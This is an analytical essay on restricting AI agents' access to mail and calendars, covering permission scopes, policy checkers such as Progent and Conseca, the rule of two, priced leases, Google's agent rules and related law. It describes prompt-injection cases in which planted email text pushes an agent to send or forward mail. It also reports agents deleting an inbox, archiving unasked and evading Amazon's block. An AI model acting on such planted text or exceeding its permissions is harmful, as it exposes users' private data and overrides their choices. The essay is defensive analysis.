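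The agent could do anything covered by the scopes Maya allows, including reading her whole mailbox or putting text from it into a calendar invitation to an outsider. Zhu and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantee to avoid sending users many detailed requests. Even so, in simulations of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. A user who always chose "Always allow" soon stopped seeing requests, but by then she had given the agent standing access again.

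The smallest sufficient set of permissions can also be hard to define. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the tables in which Google and Microsoft list their permissions. For about 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3% of the Google ones, there were at least two sufficient sets of permissions, neither of which contained the other. For example, to read certain details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, a program could use either a scope that allows 286 operations, some of which change data, or a read-only scope that allows 565 operations across many more services. The better choice depends on whether the user worries more about data being damaged or exposed. MiniScope counts operations, so it would choose the first. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request.

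Counting operations has another odd result in Google Calendar. The scope calendar.events.owned covers only calendars the user owns, while calendar.events also covers calendars other people have shared with her. But calendar.events.owned permits more kinds of operation, so MiniScope ranks it as broader and would give Maya's agent calendar.events instead.

### Asking once for a whole workflow

 

*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026), a proposal from two Huawei engineers, changes OAuth less than MiniScope does. It addresses the problem of an agent that discovers at each step that it lacks a scope. Such an agent has to send the user back to a consent screen each time, and it may get stuck halfway through a task.

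Under the draft's design, each tool's description can list the scopes the tool requires. The agent plans its steps, collects the scopes for all of them, and removes duplicates and any scope already included in a broader one on the list. It then makes one request to each authorization server. In the draft's example, an agent reads a document, updates it and creates calendar events. If permission to write documents includes permission to read them, the agent requests two scopes for the three steps.

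Maya's mail and calendar are both with Google, so she would see one consent screen for the invoice task. If her calendar were with Microsoft, she would see two. The request would leave out her documents and, if the agent planned well, permission to send mail. But the scopes would be no narrower than today's, so the agent could still read every message. The agent also draws up the list, and the draft provides no independent check that the list fits what Maya asked for.

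Jia and Peng also acknowledge that the agent holds every permission throughout the task and keeps them all afterwards unless something removes them. They recommend that it exchange its token for a narrower one after each step and revoke its tokens when the work ends. They acknowledge too that users may approve a long list of permissions without understanding it, so they recommend grouping the permissions by step. Maya would then see "find the invoice" beside the mail permission, which is more than Google's screen shows her now, but the agent could still use that permission for other purposes.

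The draft appeared in February 2026, and its authors revised it in August. It is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the OAuth standards, and anyone may submit one. Its first page is labeled "Standards Track" because its authors hope it will become a standard. It expires on 15 February 2027 unless they renew or replace it, and no provider has to follow it in the meantime.

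## Permissions narrowed by policy and limited in time

A general assistant can hold a broad token and still have little power at any one moment if separate software checks each action before it reaches the account. This approach suits many jobs that PAuth handles badly, because a rule can allow a range of actions instead of one exact sequence. However, the account provider still accepts the broad token, so a thief who copied it could bypass the checks.

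### Rules on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. The checkpoint applies a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a named tool and can set conditions on the details of the request. Progent blocks anything that no rule allows. No language model takes part in the check, so the wording of an email cannot affect it.

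For Maya's invoice, the first policy might contain these rules. The tool names are invented.

```
allow  search_mail    when query matches "dentist"
allow  read_message   when id is anything
allow  create_event   when number of guests = 0
```

A language model writes this policy from Maya's request before the agent has read any mail, and it can propose changes as the agent works. Suppose the search returns three messages and the model proposes limiting read_message to those three. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. The new one allows nothing that the old one blocked, so Progent applies it at once. If a line planted in one of the messages then leads the model to add send_mail, the solver finds that the change would expand the agent's permissions, so it needs approval. Without approval, the agent's permissions can only shrink, a property Shi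 and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% in tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, workplace messaging, travel and office work with attackers' instructions planted in the data. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still finished about as many ordinary tasks as without Progent.

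Those figures mostly reflect how well the model wrote the rules. In the main tests, the software approved every widening automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee never stopped anything. The first policy, with no later changes, cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Human review brought the rate to zero, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who would reject any malicious address, which largely determined the result. The solver's clearest practical benefit is reducing the number of questions users must answer. Only 6% of the changes widened a policy, so a real user would have had to consider only those.

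Progent does not prevent harm from actions its rules allow, such as using a false payment date from a forged invoice. The researchers excluded two similar travel attacks, in which planted text steered the agent towards a different but real hotel.

### Rules written before the agent reads anything

Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) present in *Contextual Agent Security*, also has a language model write a policy for each task, but the model never sees the mail. It receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and "trusted context", meaning information that the developer thinks an attacker can't control, such as the date and the user's own name. Each rule comes with a reason in plain language, so that a person can check it. For Maya's mailbox, Conseca might produce this:

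```
search_mail    allowed if the query contains "dentist" or "invoice"
               Reason: the task is to find the dentist's invoice.
read_message   allowed
               Reason: the payment date may be in any search result.
create_event   allowed if there are no guests
               Reason: the date is for Maya's own calendar.
send_mail      not allowed
               Reason: the task does not involve writing to anyone.
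```

A planted message cannot loosen these rules, because the model wrote them without access to it. But the model also can't identify which message contains the invoice, so its rules have to let the agent read any of them, whereas Progent could narrow that rule after the search. Conseca also handles requests such as "do what my manager's email asks" poorly, since the right rules depend on an email that the model isn't allowed to read. Tsai and Bagdasarian call this a fundamental limitation. The other one they name is that a policy can only be as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants.

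Developers also have to decide what to trust. The prototype trusts email addresses, although the researchers note that an address can be long enough to contain an instruction. Trusting addresses may be safe among colleagues on a company's own domain, but a personal mailbox also receives mail from strangers, who choose their own addresses.

The researchers gave an agent 20 tasks involving files and email, and ran each one five times under four sets of rules.

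| Rules | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Allow everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Forbid every change | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The agent completed two fewer tasks with Conseca than without it, but a simple ban on deletion reduced the total by nearly as much. The agent was basic, used Google's now outdated Gemini 1.5 Pro, and tended to get stuck after a refusal, so some of the drop may be due to the agent itself.

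The evidence on security is much more limited. It comes from one planted email containing a request to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

Neither system's rules depend on what the agent has already done. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that sending one email can be harmless while flooding an inbox is not. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticize both systems for focusing on single interactions. Their alternative gives every tool fixed labels, tracks how information moves between tools, and blocks certain paths or asks the user about them.

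### The rule of two

The rule of two, which the AEPD has adopted, is a simpler limit. Without supervision, an agent should not combine all three of untrusted input, private data and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies this limit to a session, the period in which an agent keeps the same context. Meta intends the rule to hold until software can reliably detect prompt injection.

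The rule is based on the assumption that some planted instructions will get through. A study of 12 published defences, described by Simon Willison (2025) in *New prompt injection papers*, supports this. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but researchers who kept adapting their attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. This is a reason for caution about Progent's 1% attack success rate, although Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of adaptive attack, which raised the rate only slightly.

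An email assistant has two of the three properties as soon as it opens a message. The dentist's invoice is untrusted, because it comes from outside, and it is also private. Creating the calendar event adds the third property, because it changes something, so Maya has to give something up if the assistant is to follow the rule.

| What the assistant does without | What this means for Maya | What she loses |
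|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from senders she has approved | It can't find the first invoice from a new dentist |
| Private data | It sees none of her mail | It can't do the task |
| Freedom to act unsupervised | It prepares the event and she confirms it | She has to be there to answer |

Restricting the assistant to approved senders also gives incomplete protection, because an attacker could take over the dentist's account. Asking for confirmation interferes least with the task, but Meta acknowledges that a user might blindly confirm a warning. Meta also acknowledges that the rule is poorly suited to background work, such as checking for new invoices overnight.

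An agent can sometimes swap one property for another during a session. If the assistant needed the dental practice's address, it could look that up on the web, then give up web access before opening Maya's mail. A planted instruction on the web page might still affect what the assistant did next, but it could not send her mail out.

Two properties can also be enough to cause harm. In a later correction, Willison objected to a diagram in Meta's post that labeled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things "safe". An agent that obeys a planted instruction to delete files can do serious damage without reading anything private. The rule also doesn't address an agent's own mistakes, such as when agents deleted Summer Yue's inbox with no attacker involved.

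### Elastic least privilege

Under the rule of two, an agent with two of the properties can hold any amount of access for as long as the session lasts. In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, which adds prices and time limits. They did not test it in an experiment. The figures in their example are illustrative, and they ran only a short simulation to draw a chart.

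The proposal sets three limits on an agent's access:

- The baseline is the access it holds at rest, which costs nothing.
- The envelope is the most it can acquire unless its owner changes the policy.
- The ceiling is a set of actions and combinations that it may never have. In the example, these include deletion, administrative changes and the three properties in the rule of two.

An agent gets any access beyond the baseline on a temporary lease. The issuer, a component outside the model, provides the credentials and withdraws them when the lease ends. Holding this extra access draws on a budget that refills steadily, and the agent can stop drawing on it immediately by returning the access early. If the budget reaches zero, the issuer revokes all access above the baseline.

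Each kind of access has a weight, such as 1 for reading, 3 for writing, and 9 for administering (changing settings or deciding who may do what). The longest lease is 60 minutes divided by the weight, so an agent can have read access for up to 60 minutes at a time and write access for up to 20.

A multiplier, s = 1/(1 − p), raises the price of access as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of three properties. Here p is the share of those properties that the session would have if the request were granted. An agent that reads a public web page has one of the three, so p is 1/3 and s is 1.5. If it then opens Maya's private documents, p rises to 2/3 and s to 3. If it next tries to send an email, p would be 1 and the price infinite, but the issuer refuses the request before calculating a price.

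The full cost is:

```
cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + ...)
```

Each w is the weight of one borrowed permission, and each h is a surcharge for frequent requests. The surcharge starts at 1. In the example, every earlier request, including any that the issuer refused, adds 0.25, and each addition halves every 30 minutes. The price therefore rises steadily for an agent that keeps asking for more. Because s applies to everything the agent has borrowed, moving towards a forbidden combination also raises the price of the permissions it already holds.

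Ending a lease does not reset p, because the properties are "sticky". A session that has read private data counts as having it until the agent's context is discarded. Otherwise, an agent could read Maya's mail, return the access, and then ask to post on the web with the mail still in its context.

Pricing access is an older idea than AI agents. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, suggested that intelligence staff spend tokens according to the risk of the documents they opened. Later researchers worried that such schemes would burden people with constant budgeting. Parkinson and colleagues argue that software can compare prices without getting tired, though it also lacks an employee's fear of an audit. They therefore propose showing the agent the price of each option and what it is paying for access it isn't using.

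### Maya's task at the paper's prices

Suppose Maya's assistant has no permissions when idle, and its envelope lets it read mail and write to her calendar. Its budget is 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute, as in the paper's example.

| Minute | Request | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read mail, which brings untrusted input and private data | 3 × 1 × 1 | Allowed at 3 units a minute |
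| 2 | Return the mail access and create the event | Would complete the forbidden combination | Refused |
| 5 | Create the event in a new session that receives only a date Maya has checked | 1.5 × 1.46 × 3 | Allowed at about 6.6 units a minute |

Reading mail raises the multiplier straight to 3 because a mailbox adds two properties at once. The two earlier requests make the surcharge 1.46 at minute 5. If the assistant holds calendar access for one minute, the whole task uses about 13 units, six of them for mail.

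The budget is therefore no obstacle, but the ceiling blocks the task as Maya phrased it, and a larger budget would not permit the event in the first session. Parkinson and colleagues allow two ways around this. The owner can approve a single exception, or a trusted step can pass cleaned-up information to a separate session, as Maya does when she checks the date. Either way, she has to answer a question, as she would under a strict reading of the rule of two.

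The result depends on whether adding a calendar event is labelled as using an "external or state-changing channel", which the third property covers. On its face, the phrase includes a calendar, but in the paper's example, which involves code repositories, only writing to public repositories has that label. If someone decided that an event without guests was as private as a non-public repository, the issuer would allow it at minute 2 for about 11 units a minute, and Maya would not be asked. That would be safe only if something prevented the assistant from adding guests, which Google's calendar scopes do not do.

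The budget protects a mailbox less well than the code repositories in the example, where a planted instruction leads an agent to request one private repository after another. The rising charge limits the agent to eight, and the owner receives a single question covering 22 further requests, which should look suspicious. A mailbox counts as only one resource, however many messages it contains. Reading it uses 3 units a minute while the budget refills at 5, so the budget never falls. Even if the assistant renewed its lease every hour, the surcharge would raise the rate only to about 3.25. An agent with a long-running job could keep reading Maya's mail for months. To limit this, the issuer would have to charge for individual messages or searches, or set a much lower refill rate.

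Prices might still lead an agent to choose narrower access, but nobody knows whether agents would respond to them. In tests, labels showing how powerful a tool is have led agents to choose over-privileged tools less often, but not reliably. Training may work better. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a model trained to use less authority behaved safely in all 1,020 runs on kinds of task it had not trained on, compared with 689 for the untrained model. However, the trained model came from a training run selected as the most stable of three. On a set of routine tasks, this model succeeded safely 97.6% of the time, compared with about 86% for each of the other two.

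### Who writes the rules

Unlike a company, Maya has no security team to write policies and decide what her agents must never combine. She could choose a few settings herself, but participants in Yan's study got no extra protection from doing so. The company that makes the assistant could write the rules for her, but it also wants its product to seem capable, and a refusal looks like a fault. The remaining option is a language model, which can write a new policy for every request.

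Models make errors here that are hard to spot. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a model that translated written requirements into rules in one attempt. Of the policies meant to deny something, 62.5% were wrong. The model often set the default to "not allowed" but left out the rule that prohibited the action. It also left out the owner condition in 60% of the policies that depended on ownership. Another typical error was turning "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. The equivalent for Maya would be a rule that let her assistant write to any dentist. Such rules run without an error message, so only someone who compares them with the original request would notice the mistake.

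Conseca's plain-language reasons are meant to help with that comparison, but a reason can differ from its rule. According to the reason in the paper's sample policy, replies may go only to a list of work addresses, but the rule allows any address at the company's domain. A user who read only the reason would think the policy was stricter than it was.

People also leave out requirements when they code rules by hand. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had a model draft rules, then criticize and revise them, with formal checks on the result. On a benchmark of medical tasks, these rules covered substantially more of the written requirements than rules people had coded by hand for earlier work. So the high error rates for a single attempt are a reason to check a model's draft, but they don't show that a person would do better.

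*ActGov* (2026) describes one way to check. A model may propose policies, but the system uses them only after a solver has confirmed that they preserve certain fixed rules, such as a ban on outgoing actions that derive from planted text. This works well for dangers that someone has foreseen. But the solver can't check whether a policy matches what Maya meant by "the dentist's invoice", because her meaning isn't written in a form it can use. *ToolGuardian* (2026) makes the same point about its own fixed rules, which will produce the same wrong decision every time if they are wrong.

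A model should be allowed to narrow a policy freely, since the worst result is an agent that can't finish its task, but it should have much less freedom to widen one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that planted text could cause Progent's updates to loosen its rules. In Progent's current version, the solver detects any loosening, but a person or a fixed rule still has to reject it.

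Strict rules also have drawbacks. An agent that is refused an action may try another route, ask the user or give up, and in several of Conseca's tasks it gave up. Elastic least privilege also creates a new kind of attack, in which a planted instruction could make the agent use up its whole budget. The attacker would steal nothing, but Maya would be unable to use her assistant until the budget refilled.

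### What the agent still knows

When a lease on Maya's mailbox ends, the assistant can no longer fetch messages, but it still has those it has already read. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that requiring approval before an agent sends something "does not undo the sensitive read". If the search for the invoice also returned Daniel's message about his biopsy, his diagnosis stays in the context. Maya might then use the same conversation to get help with a post on a public forum. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), the kind of agent it examines has no internal barrier between a later task in a long conversation and what remains from an earlier one.

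Sticky properties address this by restricting the whole session, but Parkinson and colleagues assume that the session's context, memory and stored copies disappear when it ends. Many assistants are designed to remember facts between conversations. If Maya's assistant had saved a note about Daniel, a new session could start with private information while the issuer treated it as having none. To prevent this, either the label would have to apply to every session that used the note, or the assistant would have to delete the note when the session ended.

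Software can also track particular pieces of information. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) keeps a record of sensitive values outside the agent's own memory and checks later messages for them. This should work well for an account number or a password-reset code, which has to stay the same to be useful. It would probably work less well for Daniel's illness, which the agent could describe in many ways.

A more reliable approach is to limit the information that passes from one part of the work to the next. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent reads untrusted material and sends short, restricted hints to another, which takes the actions. For Maya's invoice, the hint could be only a date. A forged invoice could still supply the wrong date, but a date field couldn't carry an instruction or Daniel's diagnosis. The method is much harder to use for answering a letter, because the second agent needs to know what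 the letter says.

Time limits also have to cover actions that are already waiting. If Maya's assistant schedules an email for the morning and she withdraws its sending permission overnight, the email may still go out. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority and stamping every approved action with the current number. If the authority has changed by the time an action is due, the system rejects the action and requires a new approval. Shajari has tested this only with simulated financial trades.

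## How account providers enforce limits on agents

Policies and leases restrict an agent only when its requests pass through the software that applies them. Every request for Maya's mail goes to Google's servers, so Google can refuse it even if Maya and her assistant have both allowed it. Account providers had this power long before AI agents existed, and used it mainly to decide which applications could ask for access. In November 2026, Google also began using it to control how agents connect and what their makers may do with the data.

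### Vetting before the first user

A developer who wants to offer an assistant for Gmail must pass Google's application review. The developer tells Google which scopes the application needs and why, publishes a privacy policy, and records a video showing how the application uses the data. Google allows its restricted Gmail scopes only for certain kinds of product, such as mail programs, backup services and productivity tools. Until the review is complete, users see a warning that Google has not verified the application, and at most 100 can connect it. People who write a program for their own account and companies that write one for their own staff can skip the review.

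If the application can send restricted data to its developer's servers, the developer also needs a Cloud Application Security Assessment, in which an approved laboratory checks how well the application protects the data. The developer must renew the assessment every year.

These checks measure how well a company protects mail from thieves, but not whether its agent follows instructions. An assistant like Emily's, which archived messages when she had only asked for advice, could still pass if its servers were secure.

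Google's rules on data use still apply after approval. The developer may use Gmail data only to provide or improve features that users can see in the application. It may not sell the data, use it for advertising or train general AI models on it. Its employees may read messages only in a few situations, such as when the user has agreed to show them a particular message. These rules limit what the data is used for, which a scope cannot do. But Google cannot directly see what happens on another company's servers, so it relies on assessments, complaints and the threat of cutting off access.

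Microsoft's basic check, publisher verification, confirms which organization is behind an application and adds a badge to the consent screen. It does not examine how the application handles data. Microsoft also runs a fuller security certification, which is optional for developers.

### When an administrator decides

If Maya connects an assistant to her work account, her employer's administrator can overrule her. In Google Workspace, Google's paid service for organizations, administrators can trust, limit or block each application. They can also restrict a whole service, such as Gmail, to the applications they trust. By default, adult users can connect any application the administrator has not configured. Google sets a stricter default for school pupils under 18.

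In 2025, Microsoft tightened its default setting for user consent. In organizations that let Microsoft manage this setting, employees can no longer approve a third-party application's access to their files, mail or calendars themselves. They have to ask an administrator, who can approve the application for everyone or refuse it.

Many small organizations never change such settings, so the default often determines whether an employee needs approval to connect an assistant. At such a firm, Maya could connect an assistant to Gmail in a minute but would have to wait for approval to connect it to Outlook.

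An administrator's approval can also replace the employee's. In Microsoft's system, once an administrator grants an application permissions for the whole organization, employees see no consent screen for those permissions. Google's similar feature, domain-wide delegation, lets an application act for any user in the organization. An administrator probably judges an application better than a hurried employee, but a mistaken approval can expose every mailbox at once.

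Google has added controls for AI. *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) describes a control center that shows administrators how staff use AI in Gmail, Drive and other services, alongside the rules that prevent data leaks. At companies that use Google's Gemini Enterprise product, an administrator must first authorize the connection for developers and list the MCP servers they may use. Agents that employees build in Workspace Studio, a no-code tool, have had their own identities and access controls since August, according to Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026).

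Maya has no administrator at home. There, the provider's rules for developers have to do the work.

### Google's change of 24 November 2026

Until recently, companies that wanted their assistants to use Gmail wrote their own tools to send requests to the interface Google offers to all programs. In April 2026, Google began testing an alternative, an MCP server for Gmail that it runs itself. According to Google's *Gmail API release notes*, agents could use it to read mail, create drafts and label messages.

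Google opened such servers to developers generally on 24 November (*Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control*, 2026). They cover Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks. Maya's assistant would still need a token with her permission, but Google would now write the tools the assistant used to search her mail and create the event. Google could also change or withdraw a tool without asking the assistant company.

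Google also released a command-line tool for agents that run on a user's own computer. Both people and agents operate it by typing commands. The Next Web's *Google made Gmail and Drive easier for AI agents to use* reported that the instructions for an earlier version on GitHub included a guide for OpenClaw, the software behind the agents that deleted Summer Yue's inbox.

Google says that both routes have built-in user confirmations, audit logging and administrator controls. Confirmation protects users better if the provider requires it. Assistants already request confirmation before they send mail, but their own software controls this step and may have a fault or a permissive setting. If Google's server held the message until Maya confirmed it, a misled assistant could not skip confirmation, though she could still approve the message without reading it.

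The MCP tools can also return summaries prepared inside Google's systems, whereas the ordinary interface returns the raw data. Less of Maya's mail might then reach the assistant company, but the assistant would depend on Google's summary to include the payment date.

A new contract, the Workspace AI Tools Addendum, requires any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent" to use Google's Workspace MCP servers from 1 February 2027. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) quotes this clause and adds that the next one forbids disguising an agent to avoid the requirement. If a tool breaks either rule, Google can restrict it, remove its access or suspend the developer's account. Programs without AI, such as a nightly backup, can continue as before.

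After that date, the ordinary interface will still accept agents' requests up to the limits of Google's free tier. The requirement therefore depends mostly on the developer's promise to comply, backed by a rate limit.

On 26 November, Smith found that the public Gmail server could create drafts but not send them. Google's scopes cannot express that limit, so the assistant's token would still allow sending through Gmail's ordinary interface. A thief who copied the token could send email in Maya's name, even though the MCP server has no tool for sending.

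Google's documentation had reserved sending, replying and forwarding for partners, but the list of tools changed almost at once. On 27 November, *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that the documentation now described those three actions and four other mailbox tools. Kowalski explains which scopes the tools need and how they count against a project's free quota, which suggests that ordinary developers can use them.

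Some tasks may still get harder. When Smith compared the two routes, the Gmail server could not download attachments, such as an invoice sent as a PDF. It also could not notify an agent when new mail arrived, so an assistant that entered every future invoice in her calendar would have to keep checking for new mail.

### What the assistant company may do with the data

The addendum's data terms go further than the technical change, because they apply after a message has left Google. Smith describes four main restrictions:

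- The company may process Workspace data only "to fulfill active, user-authorized tasks".
- It must delete the data when the user disconnects.
- Google may limit how long it keeps certain material derived from the data to 30 days.
- It may not use the data to train, fine-tune or evaluate models, or to build a product that competes with Workspace.

The first restriction limits the company to roughly what Maya has told it to do. Searching for her invoice is an active task that she authorized, but building a profile of her friendships from the results is not. Scheduled work is less clear. If she asked the assistant in March to record every dental invoice, checking her mail in November probably still counts. If the assistant reads her mail overnight to prepare suggestions she never requested, the company would have to argue that she authorized this in advance by connecting her account, and the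 word "active" makes that argument difficult.

The rule requiring deletion on disconnection would cover the messages the company still holds after Maya revokes its token, both her own and Daniel's message about his biopsy. But the rule is part of a contract between Google and the developer, so neither Maya nor Daniel could easily enforce it, and Daniel would not know that she had disconnected.

The 30-day limit applies to what Google calls "Google Technical Information". This includes user profiles, memory indexes, maps of who works with whom, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning so that software can search for related passages. An assistant might index Maya's whole mailbox to answer questions about old contracts. If Google applied the limit, the assistant's developer would have to delete or rebuild that index every month.

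Rebuilding the index would require the assistant to read all of Maya's mail twelve times a year, which would be an odd result for a privacy rule. A company could expose much less of her mail by searching it through Google whenever she asked a question. The limit therefore favours designs that leave mail in the mailbox, but it gives companies that want an index a reason to read mail more often.

### Declaring that a program is an agent

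Google cannot tell from a single request whether a language model chose it, because a search for "dentist invoice" looks the same from an agent as from a conventional mail program. Classification therefore begins with developers declaring whether their application uses AI. According to Smith, the page where they register an application now has a checkbox for AI-powered use.

Honest companies will tick the box, especially large ones that advertise their assistants, but a developer who wants to copy mailboxes in bulk has good reason not to. Google could look for signs such as irregular request patterns, but software that indexes mail for search might look much like an agent. The ban on disguise helps mainly after Google has caught someone, because Google can then cut off access without proving that any data leaked.

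The definitions are also broad. Smith points out that they plausibly cover a personal script that passes its developer's own inbox to a language model. The developer would have to move the script to Google's servers, even though she is also the user and the account owner.

### The objections and Google's reasons

The Information reported that business customers and developers had complained that the new controls could make agents harder to build. The dispute is partly about cost. Google's most detailed published terms are for Drive.

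| Drive access | Ordinary interface | MCP server |
|---|---|---|
| Free tier | Published limits on the rate of requests | 5,000 requests a day for each project |
| Free daily allowance on the paid tier | 1 million to 20 million requests, depending on the type | None |
| Higher free limits for a company's internal tools | Available on request | Not available |

Starting 1 April 2027, Google will charge large projects from their first MCP request and will also count many failed tool calls. *Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents* (Parekh, 2026) gives the price as $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests.

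At that price, an assistant that made ten requests a day to answer Maya's occasional questions would cost its maker between $0.37 and $1.83 a year. An assistant that checked for new mail every five minutes would make 288 requests a day for each user, so 17 users would take up nearly all of a free daily allowance of 5,000 requests. A small developer could reach the paid tier quickly.

Charging for each request might discourage unnecessary reading, as the prices in elastic least privilege are meant to. At these rates, the deterrent would be weak, because reading 20,000 messages at one request each would cost between $2 and $10, which a company that valued a copy of the mailbox could easily pay.

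Another complaint is that Google's partners could do more than independent developers, even when a user gave both the same permission. If a user allowed two assistants to send mail, Google's server might let only one of them send it. Smith contrasts Claude, which can send and forward Gmail messages, with independent agents, which at the time could only leave drafts, and notes that Google had not said who qualified as a partner.

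However, TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* had already reported on 19 August, three months before the change, that Claude could send mail. The addendum removes the alternative for everyone else, because an independent developer whose users want a missing function cannot use the ordinary interface to provide it without breaking the contract. The tools documented on 27 November weaken this objection for sending mail. It remains stronger for Drive, where the public server that Smith examined could not move, share or delete files, while Claude could move and delete them.

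A provider can have a good reason to release a dangerous function to a few vetted companies first. It should then publish the requirements and give access to anyone who meets them, because otherwise developers cannot tell whether the provider is limiting access for safety or as a commercial favour to the chosen companies.

Google now regulates assistants that compete with its own, Gemini. In Parekh's illustration, outside agents queue at a toll booth while Gemini is already inside. Google's data terms raise a similar problem. *Der Nachtrag in Klammern* (2026), a German blog post, checked Google's own pages after an anonymous claim on GitHub and found that a promise from 2023 was still online. It said that human reviewers would not see content from Gmail, Docs and Drive that people used with Google's assistant, and that Google would not train on it or use it for advertising. Since 16 October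 2026, a note below the promise has stated that data from connected Workspace apps may be used to train generative models and "can also be subject to human review in limited circumstances".

Google has opened personal Drive and email accounts to human review, but its contracts with business customers still forbid human review and training, according to O’Shei (2026) in *Google opens consumer Drive and email to human review*. Google's pledge on advertising no longer covers data connected to its AI search, Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Google changes its Workspace privacy promise on ads*.

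Google barred other companies from training on Workspace data shortly after allowing itself to train on some of it. The ban itself isn't wrong, because Daniel is better off if fewer companies can use his message, and the Irish regulator considers training on private messages unlawful whoever does it. Google's exemption is unfair, and Google could end it by holding Gemini to the same terms.

Google's stated reasons are mostly about security and reliability. When it announced its usage tiers in May, it cited abuse of its interfaces and "unintended large-scale data egress", meaning more data leaving the system than anyone intended. It expected fewer than 1% of active developers to need more than the standard tier. In November, it added that the ordinary interface was designed for programs that make predictable requests, and that the servers' built-in controls would simplify security reviews.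 *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) presents the servers as part of one set of controls for companies' agents.

These reasons are serious because an agent can read a mailbox in minutes, and a single route gives Google one place to log the agent's actions and stop it. They justify logging, confirmations and limits on bulk reading, but only partly justify charging from the first request. They do not justify the ban on building a competing product, which protects Google's business.

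### Whether EU law requires equal access

The objection about Gemini still holds under the EU's Digital Markets Act, because the Act's data-access duty does not cover Gmail. The Act requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to give users and the third parties they authorize free, continuous access to the users' data, but this duty applies service by service. Google is a gatekeeper for services including Search and Android. In September 2023, however, the European Commission accepted Google's argument that Gmail was not an important gateway between businesses and consumers.

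The GDPR gives Maya a weaker right. Under Article 20, she can obtain a machine-readable copy of the data she has given a company and have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. She could use this right to move her old mail to a rival service. It does not clearly entitle an assistant to search her mailbox whenever she has a question, and it gives the assistant no right to send mail or create events.

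The EU's Data Act helps customers switch between cloud services and use two at once. Its drafters were mainly concerned with customers who could not leave their cloud provider, though an assistant company might argue that reading mail for a business customer counts as using two services at once.

General competition law is more promising. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an app for finding charging stations work with Android Auto, its system for car displays. The court held that a dominant company that has opened its platform to outside apps can be abusing its position if it refuses one, even if that app could survive elsewhere. The company may refuse if access would endanger the platform's security. If it only needs time to build the connection, it must build it within a reasonable period and can charge a fair fee.

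A company with a rival assistant could use that reasoning to challenge Google for not providing a tool, and Google could use it to defend its security measures and a reasonable price. The rival would first have to show that Google dominates a relevant market, which is uncertain for email. It would also have to show harm to competition, and Google would respond that it has built eight servers for outsiders.

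A dispute about WhatsApp is a closer comparison. Meta, which offers its own AI chatbot on WhatsApp, changed its business terms to keep other general AI chatbots off the service. The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025. Like Google, Meta used a contract to control access by companies that compete with its assistant, but Meta excluded those companies, while Google has offered them a way to get access.

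### When the user agrees and the platform refuses

Google's rules are based on the assumption that a platform may block an agent even when the user has given it access. That assumption has come before the American courts in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. When a user asks the agent to buy something, it signs in to her Amazon account and shops for her. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Comet presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser and that Perplexity released an update to get around a technical barrier Amazon had set up. Perplexity answered that the agent works for the user, with her permission, and so may do what she may do.

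The main federal law involved, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits access to a computer "without authorization" but does not specify whose authorization counts. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states held that users' consent was not enough to authorize a company to enter their Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. The court compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun, and whom the bank can turn away despite the friend's permission.

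In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney followed that approach. She found that Amazon was likely to show that Comet had entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and she ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out. The order was preliminary and did not decide the case, and the appeals court paused it later that month.

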